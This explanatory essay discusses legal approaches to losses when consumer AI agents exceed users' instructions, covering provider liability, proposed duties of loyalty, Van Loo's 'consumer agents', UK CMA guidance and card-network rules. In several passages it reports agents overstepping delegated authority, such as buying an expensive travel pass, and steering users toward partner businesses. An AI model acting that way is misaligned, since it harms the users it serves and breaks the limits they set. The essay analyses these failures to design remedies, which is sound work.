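At a banking conference in November 2026, an enforcement attorney from New York said that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026).

There are good reasons for this. The provider can fix the fault, while the user can only be more careful next time. The provider can also spread the cost. If an agent wrongly buys an $1,800 pass once in every 10,000 bookings, the average cost is 18 cents a booking. A provider could add that to its price, but the unlucky user might lose the equivalent of a month's rent.

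One objection is that a user who regrets a purchase could falsely claim they never allowed it. The provider would therefore need to keep a record of what the user authorized. Having the user pay the first $50, as credit card law allows, would discourage trivial claims.

More seriously, holding providers liable only for overreach would encourage them to seek broad grants of authority. A provider that has to pay when an agent exceeds a limit of "single tickets only" will prefer "any travel purchase the agent considers useful", which would let the agent buy a travel pass without overreaching. To prevent this, the law would have to hold providers liable for careless judgment as well, or require broad wording to be read narrowly when the provider wrote it.

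### Fiduciary duties for providers

Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that the companies that develop AI agents and those that offer them to consumers should have a duty of loyalty. They doubt that ordinary agency law will impose one, because it requires the principal to control the agent. They want Congress to create the duty by statute, starting in fields such as finance and healthcare, where fiduciary duties already exist.

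The companies would have to disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent. They couldn't steer users toward their own or their partners' products in ways that materially harm the users' interests. They could use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gave informed consent to other uses. They would also need the user's affirmative consent before certain high-stakes actions.

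Their main reason is that disclosure alone can't protect people from choices they never see. If an AI travel agent books a hotel run by its company's business partner, the user may never learn about a cheaper, better-reviewed one nearby. The harm to each user may also be too small to justify a lawsuit. Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore also want companies to report incidents to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, including cases where an agent seriously departs from its instructions.

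A duty of loyalty would not cover every failure. Operator had no evident reason to favor expensive eggs, and an agent that books an impossible connection may just be incompetent. Users would need a duty of care to cover those losses. The proposed duty of loyalty also applies only within the scope of the user's delegation. Read literally, that could exclude overreach, so a statute would have to say that the duty still applies when a company's agent goes further than the user allowed.

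The rule on high-stakes actions would prevent a company from relying on a single broad consent for everything, and the rule on data would end blanket permission to use data for advertising and model training. A company could still ask for wide discretion over low-stakes actions, but each extra power would bring more decisions under its duty of loyalty. A company that earns commissions from hotels might therefore prefer not to ask for the power to choose them.

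### A consumer law built around helpers

Van Loo's law review article *Consumer Agents* (2026) starts from a gap in American law. In the 1930s Congress passed laws that strengthened third parties who help workers and investors, such as unions and stockbrokers, but consumer law dealt only with the buyer and the seller. Van Loo wants lawmakers to encourage "consumer agents" as well, meaning any business that helps consumers in the market, including companies that offer AI shopping tools.

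The law would first remove the legal and technical barriers large businesses use to keep such tools out. It would then ensure the tools are loyal, through a fiduciary duty if necessary, because people may trust an agent too much or be unable to judge its work. For losses, Van Loo's most useful example is the credit card dispute, in which the law makes a large company investigate on the consumer's behalf. A similar process for agents could let a user complain to the bank, which would obtain the provider's logs and recover the money from whichever company was at fault.

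Van Loo addresses the objections that this approach relies too much on private companies and has limited evidence behind it. Banks' new terms give some support to the first objection, since a bank trying to avoid liability for agents is unlikely to defend the people who use them. Forcing websites and banks to admit agents could also increase losses if agents gained access before the duties took effect.

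This approach would make it easier for a provider to ask for broad consent, because its agent could work with more services. Users would be safer giving that consent if they could easily change providers and if the law required the agent to be loyal to them. Otherwise, wider access would mostly give the agent more ways to go wrong.

### The British view of business responsibility

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces consumer law against businesses, said in guidance published in March 2026 that a business is responsible for what its AI agent does, just as it would be for what an employee does, even if another company built the agent. For example, a shop whose agent misleads a customer about refunds can't blame the software's supplier.

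This rule spares the customer from having to work out which company caused the fault. The business that chose the agent deals with the customer and can then try to recover the loss from its supplier. But a small shop may be unable to test a model or negotiate with a large AI company, so it could end up paying for defects it had no means of finding.

The guidance mainly addresses agents that businesses use to deal with consumers, so it is less helpful when a consumer's own agent buys the wrong thing from a shop that did nothing wrong. But the company that supplies the agent is also a business, and under British law a business that provides a service to a consumer must use reasonable care and skill. Its terms can't exclude that duty, which could cover an agent's bad judgment as well as its overreach. If so, a broad grant of authority would protect the provider less, because a user's permission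 to book any flight wouldn't excuse the provider when the agent carelessly books one the user can't take.

### Dividing the loss by contract

The Consumer Bankers Association prefers private rules to immediate legislation. It suggests binding AI developers, merchants, marketplaces and banks to rules like those of the card networks. The best evidence for this approach is that the card networks voluntarily adopted zero liability for unauthorized charges when federal law required less. Private rules can also change faster than a statute.

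Visa has begun to write rules for payments made through agents. According to Goodwin, a company that lets users pay this way must register with the network, verify the user's instruction, apply controls that match the authority the user delegated, and keep records of each transaction. A user can still sue the company for exceeding that authority, and the records would help prove the claim.

Users don't take part in these negotiations, though, and companies can agree to leave users with the loss. The card networks had a reason to be generous because they wanted people to stop using cash. A bank that would rather keep agents out of its accounts has no such reason.

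Contracts could lead providers to seek narrower or broader consent, depending on what evidence a provider needs to avoid bearing a loss. Goodwin advises providers to record the type of purchase, the price limit, the permitted merchants, the timing and the agent's discretion over anything unspecified. A provider that must cover the loss unless it can produce such a record will ask the user for specific limits, but it has no reason to do so if a single signature under "all actions are the user's own" is enough to shift the loss to the user.
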